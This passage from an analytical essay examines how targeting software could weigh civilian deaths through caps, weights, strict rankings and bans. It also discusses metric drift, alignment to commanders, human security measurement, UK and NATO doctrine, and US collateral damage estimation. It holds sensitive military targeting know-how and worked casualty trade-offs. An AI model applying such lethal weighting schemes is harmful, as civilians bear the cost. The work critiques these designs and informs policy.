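| The state's own civilians and soldiers | 2 | 6.5 | 9 | 20 | A |
| Everyone equally | 14 | 9.5 | 10 | 20 | B |
| All civilians, but no soldiers | 14 | 9 | 5 | 20 | C |

An army that refuses to kill any foreign civilian has to choose D. Counting everyone equally and counting only civilians are both person-first rules, but they lead to different choices because the raid would kill about five soldiers.

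### Four designs

For any option, let *p* be the chance of success, and let *H*, *F* and *S* be the expected deaths among home civilians, foreign civilians and soldiers.

An army that wants mission success under a casualty cap maximises *p*, subject to *F* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap. Without a cap, it strikes now. A cap of 10 rules that out, and the raid then has the best chance of success. Another army may also put the state first but measure lives instead of launchers. If it minimises its own dead, *H* + *S*, the same cap moves it from A to B, because too many soldiers die in the raid.

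With a weighted sum, the army minimises *H* + *uS* + *wF*. The weights *u* and *w* set how much a soldier and a foreign civilian count compared with a civilian at home. If a soldier counts as much as a civilian at home (*u* = 1), the army chooses A when *w* is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 1.25, C when it is between 1.25 and 11, and D when it is above 11. State-first and person-first designs then lie on one scale, with no sharp border between them.

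A strict ranking works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes software that maximises one reward, then maximises the next without giving up any of the first. If civilians at home come first, the army chooses A. If all civilians share the top rank, it chooses C, and if foreign civilians come first, it chooses D.

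An absolute bar rules out every option with *F* > 0 before the army compares the rest. That leaves only D, and would do so even if the rockets threatened 20,000 people.

The trouble with a strict ranking is that it puts even an infinitesimal gain in the top priority ahead of a large gain in the next one, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains. Suppose a heavier bomb would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%, saving a fifth of a life at home on average. A ranking with home civilians on top would require the heavier bomb even if it killed 500 more villagers. Lower priorities count only when options tie on the higher ones, as in one of the paper's illustrations, where two routes are equally safe and the software can go on to compare their rewards. Forecasts of deaths will hardly ever match exactly, so people in the lower ranks would get almost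 no protection.

A designer can soften the ranking by treating near ties as ties. If the margin is two home civilian deaths, A and C tie, and if foreign civilians rank next, the army sends the raid. But whoever sets the margin has decided that two deaths at home are acceptable to spare foreigners, and a strict ranking was supposed to forbid such trades.

### Why a weight is easier to loosen than a cap

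Engineers often replace a limit with a weight because a single score is easier for software to optimise. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against doing this for non-negotiable requirements. They write about training neural networks, but their reasons apply quite well to war.

A cap sets a level that anyone with the data can check. If the cap is 10 and a strike was expected to kill 12, the system broke its limit. A weight of 0.6 can't be checked this way because it doesn't correspond to any particular number of deaths. Ramirez and colleagues add that an engineer who lowers a weight seems only to be tuning the software, whereas raising a cap visibly relaxes the requirement. In the launcher example, lowering *w* from 0.6 to 0.4 moves the army from B to A and raises the expected foreign deaths from 3 to 12. A minister would probably notice a cap going from 3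 to 12, but might not ask about the change in *w*.

The two designs can also lead to different choices whatever weight the engineer picks. A further option, E, is an evening strike with a 75% chance of success that would kill eight foreign civilians and no soldiers. An army that minimises its own dead under a cap of 10 would choose E, since it would lose five of its own people on average, compared with 6.5 under B. No weight on foreign deaths leads to that choice, because E has a lower weighted sum than A only if *w* is above 0.75, and a lower one than B only if *w* is below 0.3.

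Caps have weaknesses too. Ramirez and colleagues concede that software that stays within a limit during training can still break it on new data. A targeting system that stays under its cap in simulation might exceed it in a town where more people live in each house than in the simulation. They also accept weights for softer preferences, and an army has many of these, such as using cheaper missiles.

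### How a cap becomes an allowance

If civilian deaths are only capped, the number of deaths below the cap doesn't affect which strike the software recommends. Suppose the cap is 10 and the army can hit a launcher with one of two strikes. The first has a 90% chance of success and kills nine villagers, while the second has an 89% chance and kills one. Software that maximises success under the cap recommends the first, which kills eight more villagers to save, on average, a fifth of a life at home.

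People can come to read a limit in the same way. In 2003, American strikes in Iraq had a limit of 30 deaths. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting that year, said of killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein, "that's not a problem" (quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up…*). Asking a superior to approve a strike that reaches the limit takes time and invites a refusal, so an officer has a reason to care about the thirtieth death that does not apply to the twentieth.

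Charles Wald, a retired US Air Force general, and Geoffrey Corn, a former army lawyer, reject this reading of casualty thresholds in a commentary for JINSA, an American think tank. They argue that a threshold only determines which commander may decide, and that this commander must still judge proportionality and take precautions. They defend Israel's decision to raise its thresholds in Gaza and complain that critics ignore the strikes that commanders called off. By Gersten's account in Defense Daily, a lawyer blocked Wald's own strike on Mullah Omar in 2001.

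Wald and Corn are right about the law, and their account may well describe a careful commander. But software whose only instruction about civilians is the cap does not take their deaths into account once a strike is below it. A designer could supply part of the commander's judgement by combining the cap with a weight, so that every death counts against a strike and no target can justify more than a fixed number. Even a weight of 0.1 would make the software in the last example recommend the strike that kills one villager.

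Some armies also vary the cap according to the target. Michel Paradis, a human rights lawyer, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that under the American calculation, one or two civilian deaths might be acceptable for an al-Qaida member planning an attack, and more for Osama bin Laden. A cap that rises with the target's value works much like a weight, so it is less clear than a fixed cap. An outsider who learned that a strike had killed 15 people could not tell whether it broke the limit without knowing how the army had valued the target.

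### Absolute bars and small risks

A bar on killing foreign civilians is hard to apply, though it looks simpler than a cap, because almost every military action carries some chance of killing one. Even a supply truck can hit a child. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three ways to apply an absolute rule to such risks and finds fault with each.

If the ban covers any risk above zero, it forbids the truck. If it covers only certain deaths, it forbids almost nothing, since a bomb may always fail to explode. A designer could instead set a risk threshold, such as a 10% chance of killing a civilian. Two separate strikes that each carry a 9% chance would then both be allowed. But the chance that at least one of them kills a civilian is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so an order to carry out both would exceed the threshold. Huemer makes the same point about courts. If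 punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong, each conviction may seem justified, yet any working court system will punish some innocent people.

One response is to bar only intentional killing, as the doctrine of double effect does. That would give the villagers no added protection, because their deaths under A, B and C are all side effects.

A programmer might try to enforce the bar by assigning an infinite loss to a civilian death. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) illustrates the problem with this approach using a doctor who must choose between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with chances of 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If death is an infinite loss, any chance of it makes the expected loss infinite, so the calculation ranks the drugs equally. Targeting software with the same flaw would treat a strike that kills 12 villagers as no worse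 than a raid that kills one. If doing nothing also carried a tiny risk of a villager dying, the software would rank all four options equally.

Smith avoids this by keeping different values on separate scales and ignoring negligible risks, which he would define by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable. In war, this might let the army send its truck but still ban bombing an inhabited village, where a resident's death would not be abnormal. That seems the right result for anyone who wants a ban at all. However, engineers have far more practice at estimating probability than abnormality, and an army could come to regard almost any accident as abnormal.

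### One strike or the whole campaign

Small harms also add up under a per-strike cap. If the cap is ten expected civilian deaths per strike, an army that makes a hundred strikes with nine expected deaths each will kill about 900 civilians without exceeding it. AI makes this problem more pressing because software that finds more targets raises the total even if every strike is as careful as before.

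The law mostly has the same gap. According to *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018), lawyers agree that the "attack" in the proportionality rule is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign. In *Strategic Proportionality* (2020), Lubell and Cohen warn that the number of civilian deaths can become intolerable even if each attack is proportionate. The law on starting wars does address overall force, but lawyers often apply it only to the first decision to fight, and it may not apply to wars against armed groups. Lubell and Cohen propose that governments keep weighing overall harm against their strategic aims throughout a war. They present this as what the law should be, though they find support for it in general legal principles and in what states do. A project at Georgetown's Center on National Security, whose experts include Luban, is interviewing senior American, British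 and Israeli decision-makers about whether they consider cumulative harm without a legal duty to do so.

A limit on totals is possible. Israel limited how many civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, but removed that limit after the attack of 7 October 2023, according to a New York Times investigation that Reuters summarised in Dawn.

But a limit on total deaths is a poor substitute for a limit on each strike. According to an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE, attacking states usually prefer to judge proportionality over a whole campaign, because milder attacks can then offset more harmful ones. Suppose the army faces ten launchers like the one in the example and minimises its own dead. Under a cap of 10 foreign deaths per strike, it chooses B every time, so 30 foreign civilians die and it loses 65 of its own people. If it has only a total limit of 60 foreign deaths, it loses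 the fewest of its own people, 51.5, by using A three times and B seven times. But 57 foreign civilians then die, and three villages suffer strikes that the cap would have forbidden. An army that wants to protect each village and also limit the total needs both rules.

The software also has to avoid using up the total on unimportant targets. Ramirez and colleagues describe a training method that could help. It raises the weight on a requirement while the software is breaking that requirement's limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. Under a monthly limit, a run of deadly strikes might raise *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 and move the army from A to B. But a quiet fortnight would lower the weight again. Villagers would then be in more danger because few people had died recently, and the monthly limit would become another allowance.

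### When the measure drifts from its purpose

All these designs assume that the army knows how many people will die. In practice, software learns from records, and a recorded death is a measurable proxy for what the designer cares about.

Suppose investigators record only a quarter of foreign civilian deaths. An army that counts everyone equally will then calculate 5 deaths for A, 7.25 for B and 9.25 for C. It will choose A and strike now, although the true figures are 14 for A and 9.5 for B. Recording a quarter of the deaths has the same effect as counting each foreign civilian as a quarter of a person. In this example, the choice changes once investigators miss more than half of the foreign dead. A designer who believes in equality may therefore still build a system that behaves like a state-first one.

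A designer who knew the recording rate could correct the error by multiplying the recorded deaths by four. But the rate probably varies with the kind of attack. Soldiers on a raid can see whom they have killed, while a bomb may bury its victims. Software trained on such records would underestimate how many people bombing kills, and the harder it minimised recorded deaths, the more it would favour attacks whose victims go uncounted.

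A measure of military success can also stop tracking what it was meant to measure. An army destroys launchers to protect its towns, but if the enemy puts out wooden decoys and the army counts them as launchers, the number destroyed can double without making anyone safer. The villagers living next to the decoys would still be at risk.

Test scores have this problem too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) introduces measures for language models that choose targets in simulated wars. One is the average number of expected civilian deaths per strike. A strike on a railway station counts as 30 expected deaths and a strike on a bridge as 5. A model that attacks one station scores 30. If it also attacks five bridges, its score falls to about 9, although the expected deaths rise to 55. The average includes strikes on civilian sites and on sites with both civilian and military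 uses, but not strikes on purely military targets, so bombing a command bunker beneath an apartment block would not affect the score.

Drinkall presents the scores as relative indicators for comparing models, and also reports how often each model attacks civilian sites and how harmful its worst strike is. This is a reasonable use of an imperfect measure in research. It would be riskier for a defence ministry to make a low average a condition of purchase, because developers would then profit from lowering it by any means, including adding bridges to the targets. Reporting the total alongside the average would close that loophole, but others would probably remain.

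### Whether the software does what its commander wants

Engineers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals it should. For military systems, those goals are commonly defined as the commander's. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, define alignment as how closely a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs fit the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. Alignment is one of their five tests for fielding a system, along with justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. For example, an aligned munition that circles in search of targets must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires.

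The definition resembles an older military idea. Armies cannot foresee every situation, so a commander tells subordinates what an operation is for and lets them work out the details. Australian doctrine calls this guidance the commander's intent. Under that doctrine, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), it should briefly state why the operation is happening, how it should proceed and what situation it should bring about. It often includes limits and assumptions.

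A person-first army needs this standard as much as a state-first one does. If a commander orders software to spare a village and it bombs the village anyway, the commander's good intentions have not made the villagers safer. Software that replaced lawful orders with its own moral views would also be hard to hold to account, and those views might be worse than the orders.

But the definition does not cover what the commander should want. Suppose four commanders each adopt a different counting rule from the launcher example, with the ban on killing foreign civilians as one of the four. Their systems recommend A, B, C and D, and all four are perfectly aligned under the definition. Expected deaths range from 12 to none among the villagers and from two to 20 among people at home. Browne and Bailey include avoiding civilian harm among the considerations that should bind a system, and they admit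 that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a normative judgement. They do not say how a commander should weigh civilian harm against the mission.

A commander may also never have considered the question. An order to "destroy the launcher with minimal collateral damage" fits B and C, and arguably A if the commander means to strike today. The engineer who turns the order into a formula has to pick a weight or a cap, and the commander may approve the system without learning that the engineer made a choice. Testers could partly fix this by reporting which rule the system follows and how its recommendations would change under the alternatives.

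### Whether to use numbers at all

Many officers and lawyers would object to the whole exercise. Gersten told Defense Daily that casualty values came from an attempt to quantify morality once drone video let lawyers and others watch a strike as it unfolded. He thinks such numbers don't account for the fog and friction of war, and that commanders spend their careers learning to make these judgements. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, similarly object to treating the certainty an attacker needs as a fixed threshold. They think this neither reflects how armies choose targets nor puts the law's balance into practice.

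A weighted sum also raises a moral objection because it treats deaths as interchangeable once the weights are fixed. Many people think that using a villager's death to offset a death elsewhere wrongs her in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that maximising expected value, the standard method, may struggle to accommodate absolute moral constraints.

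The usual reply is that officers still make the trade when no number is stated. An officer who chooses A over B accepts nine more foreign deaths to save 4.5 of the state's own people. If deaths are the officer's only reason, a foreign civilian counts for at most half as much as a compatriot. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a casualty value, or something like it, forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable before they enter a conflict.

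The reply is good but incomplete, because deaths are often not the only reason for the officer's choice. The officer may distrust the forecast for B, or know that the launcher is about to move to a more crowded village. The implied weight then does not describe that decision well or help with the next one. Being able to consider such reasons is an advantage of human judgement over a formula, provided the officer has time to use it.

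A decision-support system can leave much of that judgement to the officer. It could show the expected deaths in each group side by side, with a range for each forecast, without adding them up or recommending an option. The officer would have to say which deaths to accept and why. With hundreds of targets a day, though, someone has to decide which ones the officer sees first, and any order favours some people over others. An autonomous weapon leaves even less to an officer's judgement, since no officer reviews the individual strike. Its designers must either give it a rule for weighing lives against each other or confine it to places where they have good reason to think there are no civilians, such as the open sea far from shipping lanes.

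## Attempts to measure human security and write it into military doctrine

Supporters of human security were trying to measure it and write it into military doctrine long before anyone thought of building it into targeting software. Researchers wanted a measure that would show where people were least safe and whether a policy helped them, while armed forces wanted instructions that a staff officer could follow.

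In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?*, Roland Paris (2001) called the term "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He argued that it gave little guidance to academics who wanted to apply it, or to policymakers who had to rank competing goals. For example, a minister who can afford either clinics or police for a province cannot choose between them on the grounds that both would increase human security. A more precise list of threats would not help the minister much either, because it would not show which threat to deal with first. Paris proposed keeping the term as a label for a broad category of research. That might suit a university department, but such a label is too broad to be a basis for military orders or software.

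### Years outside generalised poverty

*Rethinking Human Security* (King and Murray, 2002) gave the most exact answer to the problem of ranking. It proposed counting the years that a person can expect to live outside "generalised poverty". A person is in generalised poverty if she falls below the minimum in any one of several areas of life.

| Area | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|
| Income | $365 a year, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices |
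| Health | A score of 0.25, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) |
| Education | Five or six years of schooling |
| Democracy | The right to vote in at least one free and fair election, not necessarily a national one |

They also wanted to include political freedom, but thought that the existing data described governments better than they described the lives of citizens.

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a woman is still alive *t* years from now, and let *P*(*t*) be the chance that, if alive, she is in generalised poverty. Leaving aside an optional discount for the distant future, her years of human security are

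∫ *S*(*t*) [1 − *P*(*t*)] d*t*.

If a person is certain to live another 40 years and has a 25% chance of generalised poverty in each of them, she has 30 years of human security. A population's score is the average of its members' scores, with each person counted equally. Harm to a government or an army lowers the score only if it also harms individuals.

With this index, the minister could compare the clinics and the police by the years each would add. The index also accounts for future risks, so an approaching war would lower a country's score before the fighting began. King and Murray reported that the World Health Organization had agreed to develop surveys along these lines. However, the index requires a lot of data, because each person's income, health, schooling and voting rights must be recorded together, and governments tend to collect these separately.

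The index would cause a worse problem if an army used it to choose between strikes, which King and Murray never suggested. Someone who will be in generalised poverty for the rest of her life has no years of human security left to lose, so her death would not count as a loss. King and Murray put quadriplegia at about 0.2 on the health scale, which is below the minimum, so the death of a man paralysed from the neck down would not count either. Nor would any death in a dictatorship that is never going to hold a free election. Software that minimised the loss of years would therefore direct strikes towards these people. The minimums are meant to direct help to the people who are worst off, and they do, because lifting someone above them adds years.

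### Counting only violence

The Human Security Centre at the University of British Columbia chose a much narrower measure, which counted violence and left out hunger and disease. According to the preface of its *Human Security Report 2005* (2005), the UN and donor governments had no reliable data on trends in political violence, so they could not tell whether their efforts to prevent conflict were working. One reason for leaving out hunger and disease, given in *What Is Human Security?*, was that several annual reports already covered poverty, disease and malnutrition, while none covered violence as thoroughly.

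The Human Security Centre commissioned a new dataset from researchers at Uppsala University. Their older dataset counted only conflicts in which a state fought another state or a rebel group. The new one added fighting between groups when no government took part, and massacres of defenceless civilians, such as the Rwandan genocide of 1994. It also estimated death tolls. *The Human Security Audit* (2005) reports that in both 2002 and 2003 there were more armed conflicts without a government than with one, so researchers who counted only conflicts involving states missed more than half of the total. This is probably the best evidence that changing the referent of security can change what people find out, and it came from using the narrow definition of human security.

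The narrow definition excludes indirect deaths, so the dataset would include none of the forty deaths from disease in the earlier example of the bombed power station. The dataset also misses some violent deaths, because Uppsala relied on reports from journalists, charities, academics and governments, and applied strict rules about which deaths to accept. The Centre admitted that surveys of the affected population are in principle more accurate, but they cannot cover the whole world.

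The Centre doubted that anyone could or should build an index ranking states by how secure their citizens are. But it compared lists of the least secure countries drawn from separate data on war, human rights abuse and political instability, and many countries appeared on all of them. People who disagree about the definition of human security may therefore still agree on which countries are least secure. That agreement is more useful to a donor choosing between countries than to an officer choosing between two streets.

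### Severity instead of cause

Taylor Owen, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, tried to keep the breadth of UNDP's original idea without its open-ended list of threats. In *Measuring Human Security* (2003), Owen examined six existing methods and found that, in all of them, the more kinds of harm a definition includes, the harder it is to measure anything meaningful.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for Defining and Measuring Human Security* (2004), Owen criticised two ways of avoiding the paradox. Some researchers choose the list of threats themselves, which introduces their political and cultural biases. A measure based on violence, for example, leaves out 18 million deaths a year from communicable diseases. Others use whatever data they can find, but only a few large institutions can afford to collect global data, so their priorities determine what counts as a threat.

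Owen proposed selecting threats by how severe they are, whatever their cause. He counted any "critical and pervasive" threat to what the Commission on Human Security called the vital core of human lives, so that a death in a flood matters as much as a death from a gunshot. His article in *Security Dialogue* presented this threshold as a way to reconcile the broad and narrow camps. To keep the work manageable, he would study one region at a time, since a single province faces far fewer serious threats than the whole world. He would then map local data to find places where several threats overlap.

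Of the three approaches, this seems the closest to what a military planner needs, because someone planning an operation in one town wants to know what is killing people there. But Owen set no figure for "critical" or "pervasive", so somebody still has to choose one. Requiring harm to be "pervasive" is also dangerous in a specification for weapons. If software mistakes a family's car for a rocket crew's and the family dies, the harm is critical but not widespread, so it might fall below the threshold. Owen also reduced UNDP's seven categories to six by leaving out community security, so his method might miss the loss of the shrine and the graveyard in the earlier example of the levelled village.

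### Treaties, and a force that Europe never built

Governments began using the term without waiting for a measure. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister from 1996 to 2000, adopted the narrow reading and wanted to pursue human security mainly through diplomacy, economic persuasion and information. *Human Security: Defining the Elephant and Imagining Its Tasks* (Farer, 2011) lists twelve governments as founders of the Human Security Network, including Canada, Norway, Mali, Jordan and Thailand. Owen thought the narrow reading was strongly supported by its record, which included the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the International Criminal Court.

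The landmine ban succeeded without an agreed definition of human security. It is a simple constraint that can be applied without forecasting deaths or weighing soldiers' lives against civilians', and an inspector can check whether an army has mines in its stores. But it depends on governments' willingness to keep it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left because they fear a Russian invasion.

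Canada later lost interest in the phrase under a Conservative government. Gilder and Linsdell report that by 2024 its defence department was looking to develop an approach to human security. The idea had apparently led to treaties for Canada, the country most closely associated with it, but not to settled instructions for the Canadian army.

A group of experts led by Mary Kaldor went much further in 2004. Their Barcelona Report, written for the European Union's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana, proposed a Human Security Response Force of 15,000 people. At least a third would be civilians, such as police officers, human rights monitors and aid workers. The force would treat human rights as its first principle, take guidance from the people it was protecting and use as little violence as possible. Its members would be expected to risk their lives for others, as police officers do, which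 is consistent with Luban's view.

The European Union never created the force. In the same year it decided to set up battlegroups of about 1,500 soldiers each, which are ordinary military formations that can deploy at short notice. The Barcelona Report is a rare design for an entire force that puts persons first, but neither its supporters nor its critics have any record of how such a force would perform.

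### The British policy

The UK Ministry of Defence wrote human security into orders with *JSP 985 Human Security in Defence* (2024), which applies to all three services and to everything from strategic planning to the conduct of a patrol. The ministry adopts UNDP's seven categories of human security and adds an eighth, information, to cover disinformation and the loss of data on which a society depends. It also lists themes that planners should consider, including the protection of civilians, children in armed conflict, human trafficking, corruption and cultural property.

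The ministry calls human security "the right thing to do" and "a beneficial outcome in itself". It also says human security will "enable Defence to fight and win", and in the foreword a general calls it a potential "force multiplier". These moral and military justifications are compatible, but a difficulty arises when protecting people is right and does not help the mission.

The wording on that point mostly favours the mission. Human security goes into campaign plans and orders "where analysed to be key to mission success". The ministry's ability to act on its aspirations "will always be qualified" by each operation's circumstances, such as its legal mandate, tasks and resources. Staff officers must say whether they are describing an obligation, an aspiration or an intent, to avoid accidentally constraining a commander.

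Some of this is common sense, since a company with one medic cannot run a province's health service and a commander ought to know which rules are law. Every operation is also meant to include the civilian protection that the law requires, whether or not it helps the mission. But "key to mission success" is a stricter test than "possible with the resources available". An officer with trucks and time to spare could still leave a village out of the plan because the village makes no difference to the war.

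The ministry writes in JSP 985 that "Sovereign interests are put first" when explaining why it has its own approach to human security instead of borrowing one from its allies. That sentence alone does not prove that Britain ranks the state above the person. However, Gilder's encyclopedia entry *Human Security* defines the concept partly by its "placing the interests of the individual ahead of the state", and the ministry does not adopt that ranking. In the terms used here, JSP 985 is a state-first specification with a good deal of concern for persons added to it.

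That concern does constrain the armed forces. Deployed troops may not use a functioning school for any purpose unless this is "absolutely unavoidable". If an enemy is using a school, British forces should explore all reasonable options before they attack it. The law obliges them to protect cultural property during armed conflict and occupation, and the ministry aims to meet the same standard in counterinsurgency and disaster relief. Like the landmine ban, these rules specify what to do or avoid, and a soldier can follow them without a theory of security.

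The policy is weakest on evaluation. The ministry sets itself three questions: how it knows that planners are taking human security into account, how to measure human security within operations, and how to tell whether the work supports "the achievement of Defence objectives". The second could cover whether people are safer, but none of the three is explicitly about that. At headquarters, a "maturity model" tracks how far the institution has changed. There are numerical targets for women's participation but none for civilian harm. For example, women should make up 25% of the staff officers and experts sent on UN peacekeeping missions by 2028, up from 21% in 2024.

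The ministry openly gives the reason, which is that if few people come to harm, it is hard to know whether British forces were the cause, and harder still to know what would have happened without them. This is a real problem, but deterrence has it too. Defence ministries spend a great deal on deterrence even though nobody can be sure why an attack did not happen.

### NATO's principles

NATO adopted its own approach to human security, with seven guiding principles, at its Madrid summit in June 2022. Its 2010 strategy had not mentioned the protection of civilians. The new approach is meant to build the safety of populations into every stage of NATO's work and to prevent and respond to threats to "all people". It brings together five existing policies on the protection of civilians, sexual violence in conflict, human trafficking, children in armed conflict and cultural property.

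Gilder and Linsdell (2026), in *An Evidence-Based Framework for NATO's Human Security Approach*, argue that the principles lack depth and do not make clear what is distinctive about human security or what difference it would make to an operation. NATO says that it drew its approach from the United Nations, but Gilder and Linsdell point out that the UN has no operating principles to draw on. They add that the UN has scarcely mentioned human security since the General Assembly's 2012 resolution. This slightly overstates the case, since UNDP published a special report on the subject in 2022, though armies could not have worked from that report either.

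Without detailed principles, different parts of NATO have developed their own understandings of human security, which has led to "confusion and contention". Gilder and Linsdell take this finding from another scholar's work and did not survey NATO's staff themselves. In one small example, JSP 985 gives the number of NATO's cross-cutting topics as eight in one paragraph and five in a footnote. Britain also treats its programme on women, peace and security as part of human security, while NATO keeps the two separate. Some officers may doubt that human security is anything new. Gilder and Linsdell quote a warning that people who equate it with the law of war and rules of engagement may see it as "the emperor's new clothes".

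Their remedy is a framework of six principles:

1. Obey and apply international law.
2. Find out what civilians in danger need by asking them.
3. Identify who is vulnerable, and help people withstand and recover from harm.
4. Prevent harm where possible, and help people act on their own behalf.
5. Leave room for neutral, independent and impartial aid work.
6. Cooperate with other organisations.

NATO's version already includes law, vulnerability, prevention, aid work and cooperation. Gilder and Linsdell think it lacks engagement with the people affected and any effort to build their resilience and power to act. Engagement would partly answer Paris, because residents can often rank the threats in their town even if planners cannot. One town may care most about water, and another about finding out what happened to its missing men. The method works where soldiers can safely talk to people, but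 it does not help with a town that the enemy holds and NATO is about to bomb, where the software would matter most.

"Evidence-based" here means based on the literature, chiefly the Commission's report of 2003. Gilder and Linsdell did not test whether a force that follows the six principles harms fewer civilians. Gilder has worked as a consultant for NATO and the British defence ministry, and Linsdell is a British civil servant, so they know the institutions well and have some reason to suggest what those institutions could accept. The framework does not settle conflicts between a principle and the mission. If an aid convoy is using the only road that a tank column needs tonight, the commander can tell from the principle of leaving room for aid work that the convoy matters, but not whether the tanks should wait.

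### Whether armed forces have captured the idea

Some critics would say this was predictable. E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty* describes the original idea as an alternative to the first President Bush's "New World Order", in which one superpower would dominate. Within thirty years, NATO, which the United States leads, was calling human security an "essential tool".

David Chandler, a British scholar of international relations, argued in 2008 that governments had adopted human security so easily because it did not threaten them. He thought the concept exaggerated new dangers, located them in poor countries, and gave Western governments something to do abroad when they lacked a clear strategy. On this view, often called the co-optation critique, human security gives armies kinder words for what they already wanted to do.

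JSP 985 contains some support for this. The foreword describes the civilian population as "a domain of influence, conflict and control". The document says British forces should respond properly to allegations that they have harmed civilians because losing public support can damage the mission. It justifies protecting cultural property partly on the grounds that this contributes to "force protection and freedom of manoeuvre". The ministry does warn against using human security "cynically" and without substance, but one of its reasons is that this would damage Britain's legitimacy on the subject.

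The usual reply is that commanders would not consider civilians at all if doing so had no military use. A commander has a mission, too little time and many urgent requests from staff, and may well put a purely moral request last. The history of NATO's policy fits this account. NATO adopted its first policy on protecting civilians in 2016 and cited lessons from Afghanistan, where civilian casualties had made its operations less effective. Gilder and Linsdell make a similar argument from the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces have had to manage evacuations, supply civilians in combat areas and take over some work of local government. NATO's soldiers would face the same demands in such a war, whether or not anyone had planned for them.

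Krause adds that the label matters because states that adopt it start to ask different questions. Tadjbakhsh (2014) defends human security as an openly moral concept and argues that every definition in this field involves political considerations. That seems right, but it is an argument against hiding the moral reason behind the military one.

The military reason for protecting civilians applies only where their deaths make the mission less likely to succeed. Suppose an army has to get past each of two towns. Driving through a town has a 90% chance of success and kills 12 civilians, while going round it has an 86% chance and kills two. In the first town, relatives of the dead will join the insurgents, so each death lowers these chances by half a percentage point. In the second town, people have no weapons and no way to reach the insurgents, so their anger doesn't affect the chance of success.

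| | Chance of success, driving through | Chance of success, going round | Choice on military grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 84% | 85% | Go round |
| Second town | 90% | 86% | Drive through |

Ten more people die in the second town because they are harmless. An army that protects civilians for the sake of its mission protects them in proportion to the trouble they can cause, which is close to the opposite of protecting the vulnerable. If the ministry believes, as it says, that human security is good in itself, it needs to give each death some weight apart from its effect on the mission. A weight of half a percentage point per death, wherever it happens, would be enough to make the army go around both towns.

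The co-optation critique is therefore right about what comes first in these documents, but it is a poor argument for dropping them. An army that gave up its military reasons for considering civilians would no longer save the ten people in the first town, and it would still save nobody in the second.

### What software would inherit

Suppose a contractor has to build planning software that follows both JSP 985 and NATO's principles. The engineers must first decide what counts as a threat to human security. Software based on Britain's eight categories will flag a sudden rise in food prices, while software based on NATO's five topics may not. Two allied headquarters could then look at the same town and only one would see a warning. Staff officers who define a term differently tend to find out when they talk to each other, but a difference between definitions built into software can go unnoticed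 for years.

The "key to mission success" test would carry over too, perhaps without anyone deciding it should. Suppose engineers train a model on records of past operations to predict which plans succeed. Engineers routinely drop data that does not improve a model's predictions. If most towns in the records were like the second town, data on civilian deaths would hardly help to predict success, and the engineers might drop that data to simplify the model, without the planners ever having considered whether those people mattered.

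Human security also gives militaries a reason to use software that collects a great deal of information. The British ministry wants its planners to understand the grievances, motivations and internal dynamics of communities, with data broken down by sex and age. A map of where people are hungry and angry would help an aid agency decide where to send food, but it would also help an occupying army or a secret police force decide whom to watch. A specification that lists the data needed to protect people should also state who may use it and for what, because the data could otherwise be used for surveillance.

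A contractor could also pass a test that measured only whether the software takes human security into account, by adding little more than a coloured map layer that officers could switch on. A better test would run the planner twice on the same thousand past cases, once with the civilian information and once without, and count how often the recommendation changed. If it never changed, the layer would be only for display. If it changed only when the new plan also had a better chance of success, the software would be treating civilians as the army treated the first town. Only changes that lowered the chance of success in order to spare people would show that the software gave weight to their lives apart from their effect on the mission.

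This partly addresses the ministry's difficulty in knowing what would have happened otherwise, because a program can run the same case again, which is impossible in a war. But it measures the effect on plans, so someone still has to count deaths to learn whether fewer people died.

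## How civilian harm is estimated, counted and audited

Software that gives weight to civilian lives needs forecasts of how many people a strike will hurt and records of how many earlier strikes hurt. Analysts make the forecasts before an attack, in a collateral damage estimate, and investigators compile the records afterwards, in a civilian harm assessment. Much of the public evidence about both comes from the United States, where the programme meant to improve them has lost most of its staff since early 2025.

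### From a circle on a map to a number of casualties

The Joint Chiefs of Staff built their 2015 method around five questions:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as toxic chemicals within the weapon's reach?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
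5. Are those effects excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts work through the second, third and fourth questions at up to five levels of detail. At each of the first four levels, they draw a radius around the target and look inside it for houses, schools and anything else of concern. If they find nothing, they rate the risk as low and stop. Otherwise they go on to the next level, where they specify the weapon more precisely, which usually shrinks the radius.

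| Level | Attack the analyst considers | Risk the analyst may call low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US arsenal | Under a 10% chance of a serious wound to someone standing in the open |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | The same |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse | The same |
| 4 | Usually a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target | Under 1% on a measure of blast damage to nearby buildings |
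| 5 | The same attack, with an estimate of the people within reach | Casualties no higher than the cut-off value |

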